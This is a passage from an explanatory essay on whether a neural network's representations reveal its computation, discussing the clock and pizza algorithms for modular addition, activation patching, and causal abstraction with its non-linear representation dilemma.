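The method can also produce false matches. For example, one system shifts endless strings of two symbols by one place, and another does the same with three symbols. In the ideal, infinite-dimensional version of the method, their operators match perfectly. But a shift leaves two states unchanged in the first system (the strings that repeat a single symbol) and three in the second, so no one-to-one mapping between their states could preserve the dynamics.

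Godara and colleagues propose an alternative that considers only alignments that come from an actual matching of states. It did much better in their tests, but they had given it a family of possible matchings that included the right one. A neuroscientist comparing two animals would have to guess which family to use.

Even if we knew exactly which systems were conjugate, we could count the two wirings of A and B as equivalent, although they respond differently when an input reaches only B. Tolmachev and Engel similarly point out that networks whose fixed points are laid out with the same topology can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs.

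### The clock and the pizza

The most closely studied example of one representation with two proposed computations is modular addition, or addition that wraps round like the hours on a clock face, so that 8 + 6 = 2 when there are 12 numbers. Small transformers trained on this task place each number at an angle on a circle. For a number a out of n, the position is

(cos(2πfa/n), sin(2πfa/n))

where f is a frequency, and a network usually uses several. With f = 1 and n = 12, each number is 30 degrees further round than the last.

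Researchers first concluded that such networks add the two angles, as if turning the hand of a clock. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reported that similar networks often add the two positions as vectors instead, a method it named the pizza algorithm. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) explains that the clock algorithm has to multiply parts of the two positions together, whereas the pizza algorithm's first step is entirely linear.

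| Sum | Angles | Clock: total angle | Pizza: direction and length of the summed arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 = 2 | 30°, 30° | 60° | 30°, 2.00 |
| 8 + 6 = 2 | 240°, 180° | 60° | 210°, 1.73 |
| 11 + 3 = 2 | 330°, 90° | 60° | 30°, 1.00 |
| 8 + 2 = 10 | 240°, 60° | 300° | No direction, 0 |

All sums that equal 2 give arrows on one line through the centre, like a cut across a pizza, and later layers can identify the answer from that line. But numbers on opposite sides of the circle cancel, so the arrow for 8 + 2 contains no information. At f = 2, 8 and 2 fall on the same point, and the method works for them. This may be why the 2023 paper often found several imperfect copies of the pizza algorithm running in parallel.

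The network switched abruptly between the two algorithms as the researchers varied its width or the strength of its attention. This looked like strong evidence that we can't tell from the circle alone how the network adds.

Two years later, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argued that clock and pizza networks share one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem lets one identify a number from its remainders. For example, 8 + 6 modulo 12 is 2, the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by either 3 or 4. The networks added modulo 59, which is prime, so exact remainders aren't available, but a neuron can still respond to numbers at roughly even intervals. In a pizza network, one group of neurons had a frequency of 15, so it responded about every 3.9 numbers (59/15). Each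 group narrows down the answer, and together the groups identify it. A clock network showed much the same pattern.

Both descriptions can be right. The networks do the same thing at the level of remainders, but on the circle one multiplies and the other adds. As a result, a pizza network's signal at each frequency weakens as the two numbers move apart on the circle, while a clock network's doesn't. Predicting which sums a network will find hardest therefore requires the description of the operations, though the shared algorithm better explains why such different networks succeed at all.

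*Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023) used DSA to compare recurrent networks trained on a modular arithmetic task and found that they solved it in different ways. Only some of the networks stored information in the timing of an oscillation.

### Is decoding plus intervention enough?

Supporters of representations have a good reply to much of this, which is that careful researchers don't rely on decoding alone. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner compare decoding alone to working out a word from the ripples its letters make when thrown into a pond.

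Careful researchers also change a model's activity to see whether its output changes. In *activation patching*, a researcher saves the model's activity on "The capital of France is", runs the model on "The capital of Germany is", and copies one saved component into the second run. If the answer changes from Berlin to Paris, that component carries information that affects the answer. Copying a pattern that later layers ignore would leave the answer unchanged, even if the pattern had a recognizable shape.

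Lampinen and colleagues accept decoding plus intervention as the standard, and both features in their network meet it. They worry that the resulting account may be incomplete. Researchers choose what to patch with PCA, regression or clustering, so they inherit those methods' biases and may never test the small signals. A strong intervention can also mask other mechanisms that normally contribute, making the tested one look like the only one.

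In the rank-one network, decoding and intervention can both succeed without showing how the network weighs evidence over time. Suppose an experimenter moves the state to +1 along m immediately before the choice. Every version of the network then chooses right, whatever the value of s. To learn how the network weighs evidence, the experimenter would need to move the state earlier and follow what happens. Decoding plus intervention can therefore be enough, but only if the interventions test how one state leads to the next as well as whether the state matters.

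### Testing content and mechanism together

*Causal abstraction* turns this into a formal requirement. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, start from a proposed algorithm with named variables and a map that translates the network's activity into values of those variables. The network implements the algorithm if, for every permitted intervention,

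translation of (network after the change) = algorithm after the matching change

If the map or the algorithm is wrong, the equation will usually not hold, so the test covers both what the states stand for and how they produce one another.

Their main example is a task in which a child or a network sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, in the sense that both match or both differ. The proposed algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. In a simplified version of their network, each input is 0 or 1, and four hidden units compute

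h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

Units h₁ and h₂ are both zero exactly when the first pair matches, and likewise for h₃ and h₄ with the second pair. Later units output "alike" if h₁ + h₂ equals h₃ + h₄.

For the input (1, 1, 0, 1), the first pair matches, the second doesn't, and the network answers "not alike". The researcher then copies in h₃ and h₄ from a run on (0, 0, 1, 1), where the second pair matches. Under the algorithm, the answer should change to "alike", and it does, because all four hidden units are now zero.

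The test can also reject an algorithm that gives all the right answers. When the inputs are 0s and 1s, an algorithm can solve the task by comparing the first object with the third and the second with the fourth, then comparing the results. This algorithm uses a variable for whether the first and third objects match. They match in (0, 0, 0, 1) but not in (1, 1, 0, 1), and the hidden units have the same values for both inputs, so this hidden layer can't contain that variable.

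The same approach distinguishes the rank-one networks if the algorithm includes time. One hypothesis is that the network keeps all its evidence over time, and another is that it keeps 61% of it every 100 milliseconds. Copying in a state from another trial and reading the position 100 milliseconds later shows which hypothesis is correct.

Trained networks are less neatly organized than the hand-built example. In earlier work, Geiger and others could not find the algorithm's variables in separate groups of units in a network that had learned the task. They found the variables after rotating the hidden space, so that each one corresponded to certain directions. This raises the question of which transformations other than rotation are allowed in the map.

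*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under reasonable assumptions, an unrestricted map can make any network fit any algorithm, so the map has to be restricted. Suppose a hidden layer only keeps a copy of the four inputs. A complicated enough map could compute from that copy whether the second pair matches, and the result would count as one of the network's variables. To change that variable, the map would select a hidden state that leads to the answer the algorithm requires. The equation would hold every time, even though the map, rather than the network, had computed the variable.

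Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear maps. That restriction assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which is one of the things the test was meant to help settle. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because researchers who drop the restriction have no principled way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy. Some small recurrent networks do use nonlinear codes, including one that stores a symbol's place in a sequence as the size of a vector. Geiger and colleagues knew of no example in a large pretrained language model.

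They accept the theorem and keep their definition. In their view, a contrived map still shows how to control a network on the inputs it covers, but it isn't a good explanation, because a good explanation should also predict what happens on new inputs. If a child compares pairs, the same method should work when arrows replace faces. If a map fitted the old cases by doing the calculation itself, there is no reason to expect it to predict the new ones. They cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how language models would handle unfamiliar versions of a task.

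This reply replaces a mathematical restriction with an experimental one, which is probably necessary, but the conclusion then depends on which new inputs researchers try. The circuits that Tolmachev and Engel fitted passed such a test when they correctly predicted which networks a strong distraction would disrupt. If the researchers had tested only stimuli within the training range, inhibition and saturation would have looked like the same computation.
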